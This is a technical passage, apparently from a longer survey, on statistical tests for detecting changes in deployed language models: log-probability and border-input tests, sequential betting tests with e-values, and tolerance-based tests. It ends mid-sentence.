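Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to find out how small a change the test can detect. It produces 58 altered versions of a model, from barely changed to ruined. Some are fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, with one example per step. The examples are real conversations with GPT-4, which are close to what these models already produce, so the fine-tuning should be hard to notice. Other versions have random noise added to their weights, or have a share of their weights removed, starting at about one in a thousand. The benchmark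 used five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, for a total of 290 altered versions.

For each method, they compared every altered version with its original 1,000 times and set the results against the same-model comparisons described earlier. They report the AUC, the probability that a comparison with an altered model gives a larger statistic than a comparison of the original with itself. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The table also shows the yearly cost of sampling each prompt once an hour at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

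| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| MMD on 25 prompts | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The log-probability test is about a thousand times cheaper than the other two and clearly better than Gao and colleagues' MMD test on changes this small. Its lead over the algebra-question test is within the margin of error. Longer prompts hardly helped, as the shortest of 16 prompts was only about 0.01 worse than the longest.

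AUC averages power over all thresholds, including those that would raise false alarms half the time, so it doesn't measure power at a fixed alpha. Averaging over many versions also hides how much results vary between them. A method that always detected 83% of the versions and did no better than guessing on the rest would average 0.915 too.

The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when about a thousandth of a model's weights were removed, while the algebra questions needed about a sixteenth to be removed and the MMD needed half. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. In the smallest model, one LoRA step moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as one ordinary step, and 256 LoRA steps moved them about as far as one ordinary step.

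### Prompts with two tied answers

Most endpoints don't return log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get similar sensitivity from the tokens alone by choosing prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most probable first token. They call these prompts border inputs and the method B3IT.

A model gives each possible token a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. If the top two scores differ by g and the rest are far lower, the leading token has probability 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)) at temperature T. Suppose a tiny change in the weights raises the leader's score by 0.01 relative to its rival. The table shows how the leader's probability changes for a prompt on which the two tokens were exactly tied and for one on which the leader was already ahead by 1.

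| Temperature | Tied prompt, before | Tied prompt, after | Clear leader, before | Clear leader, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.2% | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 52.5% | 99.995% | 99.996% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 73.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 99.995% | 100% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature magnifies the change for the tied prompt and hides it for the other. The paper proves a general version of this. For small changes, the chance that the best possible test misses depends only on the number of answers, the size of the change and a signal-to-noise ratio, which satisfies

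SNR² = (variance of the score shift) / T².

The score shift is how fast a token's score moves as the weights change, and we take its variance over the tokens that the model might pick. If two tokens tie for the highest score, the model picks each about half the time at low temperatures. The variance stays above zero while T² shrinks, so the ratio of the variance to T² grows without limit. If one token leads, the model almost always picks it at low temperatures, and the variance vanishes faster than T² does, so the ratio falls to zero. The paper calls this split a phase transition. The result for ties holds for almost every direction in which the weights can move, except those that shift all the tied scores equally.

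For the tied prompt in the table, the formula implies that the best test needs about 250,000 answers at temperature 1 to reach 80% power at alpha = 0.05, but only about 2,500 at temperature 0.1.

Exact ties are common, although they should never occur if scores can take any value. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues attribute them to rounding and server noise. To find ties, they send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keep any prompt that gets more than one answer. This worked for 102 of 131 commercial endpoints. Two others, both open OpenAI models on Amazon's service, have hidden reasoning, so a tester never sees the first token they produce.

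A border input for one model is usually not one for another. When two providers offer the same model, a border input at one has 2.4 times the odds of being a border input at the other. For different models the odds ratio is 1.07, which means almost no relation, so each model needs its own search for border inputs.

### Comparing the sets of answers

The theory suggests a very simple test. At temperature 0, a border input with k tied tokens should produce each of them with probability 1/k. The tester records the set of tokens that appeared in n₁ answers from the baseline, collects n₂ new answers later, and raises an alarm if the two sets differ. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues prove bounds on both kinds of error:

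- the false-positive rate is at most k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂;
- the probability of missing a change is at most p₁^n₁ × p₂^n₂, where p₁ is the share of the old set that is also in the new one, and p₂ the share of the new set that is also in the old one.

The second bound is very small for the change they expect most, in which a tie between two tokens breaks and only one of them still appears. Then p₁ is 1/2 and p₂ is 1, so with 50 baseline answers the chance of a miss is 2^(−50). They also show that no test can do much better. With n answers from each version, any test's false-positive and miss rates for this kind of change add up to at least 2^(−(n+1)), and the bounds for their rule add up to ten times that.

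The first bound is the problem, because the deployed version uses 50 baseline answers but only three new ones per input. With two tied tokens, the 50 baseline answers will almost certainly include both, so the first term is negligible and the second is 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%. The actual false-positive rate is also about 25%, because an unchanged model triggers the alarm whenever its three new answers are all the same token.

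| New answers per input | False-positive rate, two tied tokens | Bound on it, three tied tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 89% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 40% |
| 6 | 3.1% | 26% |
| 11 | 0.1% | 3.5% |

A tester who wants a false-positive rate of at most 5% therefore needs six new answers for a two-way tie and 11 for a three-way tie. Using several inputs raises the rate if a mismatch on any of them counts as an alarm, as in the paper's pseudocode. With five inputs and three new answers each, an unchanged model would trigger an alarm 76% of the time.

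Real ties are also uneven. Suppose noise makes the server return one of the tied tokens nine times out of ten. Three new answers will then be identical 73% of the time, and the rule will raise a false alarm each time. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes the tied tokens are equally likely.

### Averaging over inputs

In their experiments, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues replace the rule with a graded measure. For each input, they calculate the total variation distance between the old and new answers, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in the tokens' frequencies. They average this distance over five inputs and compare the result with a threshold.

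Averaging helps because chance rarely affects most of the inputs in the same way. With an even two-way tie, the distance is 0.5 if the three new answers are all the same and 0.17 if they are split two to one. The average exceeds 0.4 only if at least four of the five inputs give three identical answers. With the same 15 new answers, an unchanged model exceeds this threshold 1.6% of the time, compared with a 76% false-positive rate for the any-mismatch rule. If the model has changed and all five ties have broken, the average always exceeds 0.4. The distance also handles uneven ties better. If the baseline's answers were split 90 to 10 and the new ones are all the more common token, the distance is only 0.1.

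These percentages assume even ties and independent inputs, which the tester can't take for granted, and the theorem on false positives covers only the comparison of sets. The threshold therefore has to come from data. For live services, the paper uses 0.5 and requires the average to stay below it for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. It justifies this threshold by saying that a distance of 0.5 marks the move from two tokens to one, but that doesn't establish a false-positive rate. A clean break of five even ties also puts the average almost exactly on the threshold, where small imbalances in the baseline answers determine whether there is an alarm.

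A permutation test would restore the bound on the false-positive rate. The tester can shuffle the 50 old and three new answers within each input and recalculate the average each time. If the old answers were split 25 to 25 on all five inputs and the new ones are unanimous on each, the p-value is about 0.0008. The test requires the server's noise to be the same on both dates, but it doesn't require even ties.

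On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 for $2.20 a year. The MMD test, also run at temperature 0 for a fairer comparison, reached 0.61 at that price and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. After a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT still had an AUC of 0.87. The log-probability test remained slightly better where it was available. Spreading 50 answers over five inputs worked better than taking all 50 from one input. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues chose their final setting of five inputs and three answers by comparing results on the same benchmark, so the AUC of 0.90 may be slightly too high.

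### What a one-token alarm leaves open

An alarm from either method is evidence that the model or the system running it has changed, but it gives almost no information about whether the change matters to anyone. In the table of temperatures, a shift of 0.01 turned a 50% probability into a near certainty on the tied prompt but left the other prompt's answer unchanged. The border-input method looks for the prompts where a change shows most, so the size of their reaction doesn't measure how much the change affects ordinary users.

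Some alarms will come from changes that users could not notice. When Chauvin and colleagues monitored live services, they found one case in which the names of the returned tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a superficial edit to the table that converts tokens to text. Other alarms may come only from a change of hardware.

A negative result is also weak evidence that the model is unchanged, because the test covers only the first token of the replies to one or a few odd prompts, and some changes don't affect that token. Chauvin and colleagues give the example of a provider that shortens its answers at busy times by making the model more likely to stop. Users would get less text, but the first token would be the same. A provider could also recognise the one-letter prompt and send it to the old model, though it would risk being caught.

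The graded test, by contrast, can show that a model has lost accuracy on particular questions, but running 25,000 questions every hour would be extremely expensive. Chauvin and colleagues suggest running the cheap test all the time and starting a fuller investigation when it raises an alarm. If the tester then runs a graded test on fresh answers, its false-positive bound holds regardless of what caused the alarm, provided the tester fixed the questions and the score beforehand.

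## Testing while the answers come in

Most of the tests so far fix the number of answers in advance. The best number depends on the size of the change, which the tester usually doesn't know. A small sample misses a slight change, and a large one wastes money when the difference was obvious after fifty answers. If the tester instead runs an ordinary test after every batch and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05, which statisticians call optional stopping, the bound on false positives no longer holds.

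### Looking after every batch

Suppose the model has not changed. After every batch, the tester compares the two models' average scores on all the answers so far, using an ordinary two-sided test at alpha = 0.05. The table gives the probability that at least one of these tests rejects.

| Number of looks | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
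| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

The false-positive rate keeps rising towards 100% as the tester keeps looking. Even if the tester looks only after 100 answers, 10,000 answers, 1,000,000 answers and so on, 99% of the answers at each new look have arrived since the previous one, so each look adds a nearly independent 5% chance of a false alarm. A tester who never stops looking will therefore almost surely reject an unchanged model eventually.

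Companies that compare two versions of a web page have the same problem. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) calls ordinary p-values "wholly unreliable" for people who make decisions as results come in, but says they are right to want to work this way and need a different kind of p-value. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated surveys with no real effect and tested the data after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500. Ordinary p-values gave far more than 5% false positives, while an anytime-valid version, which keeps its guarantee whenever the tester looks or stops, stayed below 5%. Xie recommends anytime-valid methods for language models too, because people prompt them repeatedly and use their outputs selectively.

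### Betting against the null hypothesis

One way to build an anytime-valid test is to treat it as a series of bets. The tester starts with 1 unit of play money. In each round, both models answer a new prompt, and a classifier gives each answer a score of 0 or 1. Before the answers arrive, the tester chooses a stake λ between −1 and 1. Afterwards the tester multiplies the money by

1 + λ(b − b′),

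where b is the baseline's score and b′ the modified model's. A positive stake is a bet that the baseline scores higher, and a negative stake is a bet on the modified model. Here are five rounds with a stake of 0.2.

| Round | Baseline score | Modified score | Multiplier | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.44 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.15 |
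| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.38 |

If the model has not changed, b and b′ have the same average, so the multiplier averages 1 whatever the stake, and no strategy can make a profit on average. If the model has changed and the tester bets in the right direction, the money tends to grow, so a large sum is evidence against the null hypothesis.

An e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Each multiplier in the table is an e-value. The wealth process is the running product of these multipliers, which is the tester's money after each round.

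### Why the tester can stop at 20

The test rejects the null hypothesis as soon as the wealth reaches 1/alpha, which is 20 when alpha is 0.05. Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, guarantees that the false-positive rate is at most alpha.

1. Suppose the tester leaves the game when the wealth first reaches 1/α. Leaving is the same as staying and setting every later stake to zero, so it is one more betting strategy. If the null hypothesis is true, no strategy raises the expected wealth above 1, so this tester's expected wealth after n rounds is at most 1.
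2. Let p be the probability that the wealth has reached 1/α within n rounds. In those cases the tester holds at least 1/α, and in all others at least 0, because the wealth is never negative. The expected wealth is therefore at least p/α.
3. So p/α ≤ 1, which means p ≤ α. This holds for every n, so the probability of ever reaching 1/α is also at most α.

For a single e-value, the same argument is called Markov's inequality. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes Ville's inequality as its extension to all times at once.

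The bound can be close to the true rate. With a constant stake of 0.2, the wealth rises by at most a fifth per round, so it is between 20 and 24 when it first reaches the threshold. If the model is unchanged and the wealth never reaches the threshold, it dwindles to zero. Since the expected final wealth is 1, the false-positive rate for a tester who plays forever must be between 1/24 and 1/20, or 4.2% to 5%. Stopping after 500 rounds gives a lower rate, because some of the expected wealth is still in games that have not reached 20. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) does this calculation exactly and derives thresholds that can be lower than 1/α and still need no fixed end date.

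E-values also let the tester change plans. Suppose the wealth is a promising 8 after 300 rounds, and the tester gets money for 200 more. If the new rounds multiply the wealth by 3, it reaches 24 and the test rejects. The bound still holds even though the decision to continue depended on the first result. Stopping at 8 without rejecting would also have been valid.

### Fifty per cent against forty

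Suppose the score is 1 for 50% of the baseline's outputs and 40% of the modified model's, and the two models' outputs are independent. The baseline scores higher in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of pairs, the modified model scores higher in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, and they tie in the remaining 50%.

The average multiplier is 1 + 0.1λ, which is largest when the tester stakes everything (λ = 1). But then the first pair that goes the wrong way reduces the wealth to zero, and there is an 89% chance of this within ten pairs. Because the wealth is a product, its long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the multiplier,

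0.3 ln(1 + λ) + 0.2 ln(1 − λ).

The expected growth in log wealth per pair is largest at λ = 0.2, where it is 0.0101. The wealth then grows by about 1% per pair and takes about ln 20 / 0.0101, or 300 pairs, on average to reach 20.

Among pairs with different scores, the baseline wins 60% of the time if the change is as described and 50% if nothing has changed. The multipliers 1.2 and 0.8 are the ratios 0.6/0.5 and 0.4/0.5. The best bet is therefore a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a ratio makes wealth grow faster than any other bet. A test built this way is Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test from the 1940s without the lower boundary for accepting the null hypothesis, as *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive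 designs* (2026) points out.

A one-sided test with a fixed sample size needs about 306 answers per model to detect this change with 80% power, which is about as many as the betting test needs on average. But the betting test's stopping time varies widely. Half of the tests stop within about 235 pairs, 64% within 306 and 80% within 440, while one in ten needs more than 600. The fixed test is the better choice for a tester who knows the size of the change and can collect only 306 answers per model.

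The betting test is more useful when the size of the change is unknown. The next table keeps the baseline at 50% and varies the modified model's percentage. Each number of pairs is log(20) divided by the growth rate.

| Modified model's rate | Best stake | Pairs needed, best stake | Pairs needed, stake of 0.2 | Power of the fixed test with 306 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6 | 31 | 59 | nearly 100% |
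| 30% | 0.4 | 73 | 99 | nearly 100% |
| 40% | 0.2 | 298 | 298 | 80% |
| 45% | 0.1 | 1,196 | no growth | 34% |

The fixed test uses 306 answers per model even when 31 pairs would be enough, and it usually misses the smallest change. The betting test adapts to the size of the change only if its stake is adjusted too. At a rate of 45%, a stake of 0.2 is twice the best stake, so the losses cancel the gains.

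The tester therefore has to learn the stake, which takes extra answers. A simple method is to split the initial unit equally between five accounts with stakes of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The total is the average of five wealth processes, and Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) prove in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* that such an average is always a valid wealth process. When the modified model's rate is 40%, the account with the stake of 0.2 brings the total to 20 by itself once it has grown 100-fold, which takes about 460 pairs on average. The other accounts can only reduce that number, so not knowing the stake increases the number of pairs needed by at most about half.

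Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, instead start with a stake of zero and adjust it after every pair, moving it in the direction that would have paid and keeping it between −0.5 and 0.5. For this method, *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) gives an expected number of pairs of order

(1/Δ²) · ln(1/(αΔ²)),

where Δ is the average difference in scores. A tester who knew the best stake would need a number of order (1/Δ²) · ln(1/α), so the extra Δ² inside the logarithm is the price of learning. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so it shows how the cost grows for smaller changes but not how many pairs to budget for.

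### Betting with a neural network

Toxicity scores can take any value between 0 and 1, and a model can change without affecting their average. In the earlier example of two models with the same average and standard deviation, a bet on b − b′ would have an expected gain of zero, however many scores the tester collected. The bet should therefore depend on where in the range the scores fall.

The deep anytime-valid test by Pandeva, Forré and colleagues (2023), in *Deep anytime-valid hypothesis testing*, uses a small neural network φ that turns each score into a number strictly between −0.5 and 0.5. The multiplier for a pair is

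1 + φ(b) − φ(b′),

which is always positive. If the scores are only 0 and 1, φ(1) − φ(0) is the stake from before. With finer scores, the network can learn to bet that the baseline has more answers near 0.3, for example, or fewer above 0.9. The training maximises the sum of ln(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) over the pairs collected so far, so it looks for the bet that would have made the wealth grow fastest.

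Richter and colleagues apply this test to behaviour scores. With their tolerance ε set to zero, it is an exact test, which aims to detect any change in the distribution of scores, and it works as follows:

1. Set the wealth to 1 and start with an arbitrary network.
2. Draw a batch of new prompts, collect an answer to each from both models, and score the answers.
3. Multiply the wealth by 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′) for every pair in the batch, using the network trained on earlier batches only.
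4. If the wealth is at least 1/α, stop and reject the null hypothesis.
5. Otherwise add the batch to the training data, retrain the network, and go back to step 2.

Step 3 must come before step 5. If the network trained on a batch before betting on it, it could memorise which model had the higher score in each pair. Its multiplier could then be close to 2 whenever the scores differed, and five such pairs would take the wealth past 20 even if nothing had changed.

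Pandeva and colleagues prove that if the model has changed and the network eventually finds a bet that makes the wealth grow fast enough, the wealth reaches 1/α with probability 1. The proof gives no bound on how long this takes, which depends on the network. On an artificial problem with two sets of overlapping clusters, reducing the network's hidden layers from 30 units to 10 doubled the number of samples the tests needed to reach full power. Another experiment compared a classifier's outputs for ordinary images and for images altered to fool it. There, a neural-network test of fixed size had more power than the sequential tests on small samples but not on larger ones.

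A tester can also bet without any scores. Shekhar and Ramdas use the maximum mean discrepancy, the distance that Gao and colleagues use for whole answers. Their bet on a new answer depends, roughly, on whether it is more like the baseline's earlier answers or the modified model's. The threshold is always 1/α, so this test doesn't need the hundreds of reshufflings a permutation test uses to find its threshold.

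### The condition the proof needs

Richter and colleagues prove that the expected wealth stays at or below 1 by multiplying the expected past wealth by the expected next multiplier. They say the two are independent, which is wrong because the answers that produced the past wealth also trained the network that places the next bet. After a lucky run, for example, the wealth is high and the next bet may be larger.

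Their conclusion is still correct, because a weaker condition is enough. Every multiplier must be non-negative, and its expected value must be at most 1 given everything seen so far. Let W be the wealth after each batch and S the batch's multiplier. When the tester places bet t, the past has already fixed Wₜ₋₁, so it acts as a constant:

E[Wₜ | past] = Wₜ₋₁ · E[Sₜ | past] ≤ Wₜ₋₁.

Averaging over all possible pasts gives E[Wₜ] ≤ E[Wₜ₋₁], and repeating this step back to the starting wealth of 1 gives E[Wₜ] ≤ 1. The exact test meets the condition because the past also fixes the network. If the two models have the same distribution of scores, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average for a new pair, so the multiplier averages 1. A badly trained network reduces power but can't raise the false-positive rate.

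The guarantee depends on the words "given everything seen so far". Suppose that in each round the tester throws away all the money and receives a lottery ticket that pays 20 with probability 5% and otherwise nothing. The expected wealth is exactly 1 in every round, yet the tester will eventually hold 20, just as repeated 5% tests will eventually give a false positive. Richter and colleagues state their requirement as an expected wealth of at most 1 at each time, which the lottery also meets. Their test meets the stronger condition, so its guarantee holds.

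The condition is more permissive than the exchangeability that permutation tests need:

- Both models can answer the same prompt, even though this makes the two scores in a pair similar. Shekhar and Ramdas show that it is enough for independent pairs to have the same distribution when the two models' answers trade places.
- The rounds need not be alike. Server load or the mix of prompts can change during the day, as long as both models face the same conditions in each round.
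- If the null hypothesis is equal outputs, the tester can use earlier answers to choose the next prompt.

If the null hypothesis concerns scores over a prompt distribution, the tester has to draw prompts from that distribution or correct for drawing them differently. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) uses such a correction to reduce grading. The tester predicts the grade for every prompt, then obtains true grades for a sample in which some prompts are more likely to be drawn than others. Dividing the gap between the true and predicted grades by the prompt's relative chance of selection corrects for the uneven sampling on average. These chances and the stake can depend on earlier grades but not on the next one. Dividing by a small chance can produce large values, so the stake must be small enough to keep the multiplier from going below zero.

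Two common shortcuts violate the condition. The first is to ask the same 20 prompts repeatedly and then make a claim about all prompts. As in the earlier example, scores on those prompts can shift in one direction even when the overall distribution of scores hasn't changed. After a few rounds the network can learn the direction, and its bets are no longer fair. The second is to reuse stored baseline answers, which lets the network learn the chance peculiarities of that sample. A regulator with 2,000 stored answers can therefore play at most 2,000 rounds.

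### How the test performed

Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B by fine-tuning each on 50,000 unsafe answers, and saved ten copies of each model during the process. They used a commercial classifier, Perspective API, to score the toxicity of the models' answers to a public set of prompts. They ran the exact test 48 times on every copy with alpha at 0.05, using batches of 100 and at most 2,000 samples per run. The test detected a change in even the Llama copies closest to the original almost 80% of the time. It needed fewer samples for copies further from the original, and the results for Mistral and Gemma were similar.

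They also compared their test with a repeated Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a classical test based on the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. They ran both tests on the same answers from unchanged models, checking after every batch of 25 up to 4,000 samples, or up to 160 times per run. The table shows how often each test raised a false alarm in 24 runs per model.

| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
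|---|---|---|---|
| Betting test | 4.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Repeated Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 8.3% | 0% | 8.3% |

The percentages correspond to one false alarm in 72 runs for the betting test and four in 72 for the other. The theory predicts fewer false alarms for the betting test, but these counts are only weak evidence for that. If both tests were equally prone to false alarms, five alarms would split at least this unevenly about 38% of the time.

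The repeated test also raised far fewer false alarms than the first table in this section would suggest. With 160 looks at independent samples, roughly 40% of runs should produce a false alarm. Part of the reason is probably that both sets of answers came from the same prompts, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. A test that assumes independent samples then overestimates the noise and rejects less often.

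Another of their experiments gives more evidence about the betting test's false-positive rate. They compared each of the ten fine-tuned Llama copies with itself 24 times. One copy produced two false alarms (8%), and the other nine produced none. If the runs were independent, two alarms in 240 runs put the average rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. The 5% guarantee covers a test that runs forever, so a lower rate is normal for runs of limited length.

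Betting can be much faster when single answers are very informative. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes IRIS, a method for detecting companies that advertise one model and send some requests to another. Its prompts ask for random output. *SLICE* (2026), which built a sequential audit on the same prompts, reports that models are bad at producing random output and that each fails in a different way. In that study, two models each had a most frequent reply that the other almost never gave.

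In the IRIS experiments, 30% of the replies came from the other model, and each of 2,000 simulated audits could use up to 200 queries. The betting test stopped after about 28 queries on average when the other model was a different size from the same family, and after about 68 when it was a distinct model. It detected each kind of change more than 99% of the time. When only the sampling temperature differed, the test reached the threshold in less than 1% of audits. In the rest, the tester could conclude only that 200 queries were not enough.

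### Noisy scores

Scoring errors don't affect the false-positive bound as long as the scoring rule makes them in the same way for both models. An unchanged model's scores then still have the same distribution as the baseline's.

Random classifier errors reduce power. In the example of 50% against 40%, suppose the classifier gives the wrong label to one output in ten. The observed rates become 50% and 42%, the best stake falls to 0.16, and the wealth needs about 466 pairs instead of 298 to reach 20. Richter and colleagues saw the same effect when they added random noise of three sizes to the toxicity scores of the Llama copies. With more noise, the test needed more samples, but the detection rates eventually reached the same level as without noise.

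Randomness in the scores can affect the result even if the scores are right on average, although Richter and colleagues argue that it doesn't in the long run. Suppose every answer from both models has a true toxicity of 0.5, and the modified model writes longer answers. If the classifier always gives short answers 0.5 but gives long ones 0.4 or 0.6 with equal probability, its scores are right on average for both models. The two score distributions still differ, so the network will learn to bet on the difference. The test then correctly detects a change in the scores, even though toxicity hasn't changed.

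Consistent errors matter less. If a classifier halves every score, for instance, the scores still show which answers are more toxic, and the network can adapt to the new scale. Richter and colleagues also suggest that a rough substitute can be useful when no good measure of a behaviour exists. A rejection may then reflect a change in something else that the substitute measures, so the tester has to check before reporting that the behaviour has changed.

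### Several behaviours at once

A developer may want to watch toxicity, accuracy and eight other behaviours on the same answers. Running ten tests, each with a threshold of 20, could raise the probability of at least one false alarm to as much as 50%.

The simplest remedy is to divide alpha by ten and require a wealth of 200 from each test. Because wealth grows exponentially, this takes far fewer than ten times as many pairs. In the example of 50% against 40%, the average number of pairs rises from about 300 to about 530.

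The tester can also average the ten wealth processes and reject when the average reaches 20. The result by Polson and colleagues on averages applies too, even though the same answers feed all ten tests. If any one wealth reaches 200, the average is at least 20, so this method never rejects later than the first method, and it rejects sooner when several behaviours have changed together. Multiplying the ten wealths would not be valid, because if all ten scores measured nearly the same thing, the product would count the same evidence ten times.

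Richter and colleagues propose giving the network all ten scores for each answer and keeping a single wealth process with a threshold of 20. This can detect changes that testing each score separately would miss. Suppose both models give toxic answers 10% of the time and false answers 10% of the time. The baseline's toxic answers are never false, but the modified model's always are. Each score has the same distribution in both models, but their joint distribution differs. But the prompts must be able to bring out all the behaviours, and the network may need more samples because it has more to learn.

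Averaging and the joint network show only that at least one behaviour, or some combination of them, has changed. A tester who needs to identify which behaviour changed, with the same guarantee, can keep the ten tests separate and wait for one of them to reach 200.

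## Allowing a small change without raising an alarm

An exact test eventually rejects the null hypothesis for almost any update, however harmless. If an update raises the share of toxic answers from 10% to 10.5%, a betting test with the best stake reaches a wealth of 20 and raises an alarm after about 44,000 pairs of answers. If the share rises only to 10.1%, the alarm still comes after about a million pairs. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that such alarms cause delays and make a model more expensive to run, so a monitor should ignore changes that don't substantially worsen performance. The newer betting monitor of Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, still takes "nothing has changed" as its null hypothesis.

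### A fee on every pair

Richter and colleagues build the tolerance into their betting test. They measure change with the same kind of neural network that places the bets. Let Φ be the set of networks the tester could train, each of which turns a score into a number between −q and q, where q is below 1/2. If a network is in the set, so is the same network with its outputs scaled down or reversed in sign. The neural net distance between the baseline's scores b and the modified model's scores b′ is

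D = the largest value of E[φ(b)] − E[φ(b′)] over all networks φ in Φ.

In the earlier example, the score is 1 for 50% of the baseline's answers and 40% of the modified model's. The best network outputs q for a score of 1 and −q for a score of 0. Its average output is 0 for the baseline and −0.2q for the modified model, so the distance D is 0.2q, or 0.05 when q = 0.25.

D is at most 2q times the total variation distance between the two distributions of scores. B3IT also uses total variation distance, but to compare tokens. A network reaches this maximum if it outputs q for scores the baseline is more likely to produce and −q for scores the modified model is more likely to produce, but small networks may fall short of it. Since q is below 1/2, D is smaller than the total variation distance. An update that changes the scores of at most 1% of answers therefore has a D below 0.01, however much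 those scores change.

The null hypothesis is D ≤ ε. For each pair of answers, the tester multiplies the wealth by

(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε),

where φ is the network trained on earlier batches. This is the exact test's multiplier divided by a fee. The false-positive bound follows in three steps:

1. The past fixes the network before the new pair arrives. The average of φ(b) − φ(b′) is then at most D, because D is the largest average that any network in the set can achieve.
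2. If the null hypothesis is true, D is at most ε, so the average of 1 + φ(b) − φ(b′) is at most 1 + ε.
3. The curve exp(x) never falls below its tangent 1 + x, so (1 + ε)/exp(ε) is at most 1.

Each multiplier therefore averages at most 1 given everything seen so far, so Ville's inequality limits the false-positive rate to alpha, as in the exact test. At ε = 0.03, the average in step 3 is at most 0.9996. Dividing by 1 + ε instead of exp(ε) would also be valid, and very slightly more powerful.

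### Four tolerances and what the tests found

A distance of 0.0038 means little by itself because it depends on q and the size of the network. Richter and colleagues therefore measured the distance produced by a change they considered acceptable and used it as the tolerance. For the loosest setting, they used a clearly harmful change.

| Tolerance | Change that supplied it |
|---|---|
| 0.0038 | Llama 3 8B with other sampling settings: temperature 1.2 instead of 0.7, a narrower choice of tokens, and up to 250 tokens instead of 100 |
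| 0.0072 | Llama 3 8B with worked examples in its translation prompt |
| 0.0604 | Llama 3 70B with worked examples in its translation prompt |
| 0.076 | Llama 3 8B replaced by a version that someone had trained to refuse less |

For the toxicity experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B separately on five random groups of ordinary tasks, such as translation, mathematics and turning data into text. None was meant to make the model more toxic, but average toxicity rose. The model that changed most had trained on describing code, detecting stereotypes and rewriting sentences, and it was more toxic than the version trained to refuse less.

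They then ran the test 24 times on each model, with up to 4,000 samples per run, at tolerances from 0.0038 to 0.076. At the low end of that range, every run flagged every model. The detection rate fell as the tolerance approached a model's estimated distance, and at high tolerances the tests consistently flagged no models.

The one exception was the model trained on classification and translation tasks, which triggered 3 of 24 tests at two tolerances where its estimated distance was within the limit. Richter and colleagues say that this can happen with a probability of at most 8.6%. That is the chance of exactly three false alarms in 24 tests with a false-positive rate of 5%. The relevant figure is the chance of three or more, which is 11.6%. Either way, three alarms are compatible with the guarantee, but also with a higher false-positive rate.

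The translation experiment compared Llama 3 8B with Aya-23-8B, a model built for many languages. Worked examples had raised Llama's average score for overlap with reference translations from 0.168 to 0.177, while Aya scored 0.297. With the tolerance at 0.0072, nearly all of 32 runs raised an alarm after only 100 samples, even though Aya scored much higher, because the distance doesn't distinguish improvement from decline.

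The same procedure gave Llama 3 70B a tolerance eight times as large as the 8B model's, because worked examples raised its score from 0.079 to 0.121. Aya-23-35B scored 0.123, and ten runs of up to 600 samples never detected a difference from Llama without examples. Richter and colleagues suggest that examples may help large models more. The rule "tolerate whatever better prompting would do" can give very different tolerances for two models in the same family.

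### Changes beyond the tolerance that the test cannot detect

The test does not always eventually reject when D exceeds ε, although Richter and colleagues claim that it does (that it has power one). In the example of 50% against 40%, with q = 0.25, the distance is 0.05, so the null hypothesis is false at a tolerance of 0.03. The best stake, 0.2, makes the logarithm of the wealth grow by 0.0101 per pair before the fee. The fee subtracts 0.03, so the wealth shrinks by about 2% per pair. With this stake, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most about 0.2%, far below the 5% false-alarm rate the test allows.

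A larger stake doesn't help. At 0.5, the largest stake that q = 0.25 allows, the average multiplier is 1.05, which more than covers the fee. But long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the multiplier, which is −0.017 at this stake even before the fee. The distance measures the average gain from the largest bet, while the wealth grows at the rate of the bet with the highest average logarithm, which is always smaller.

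If G is the best growth rate before the fee, then

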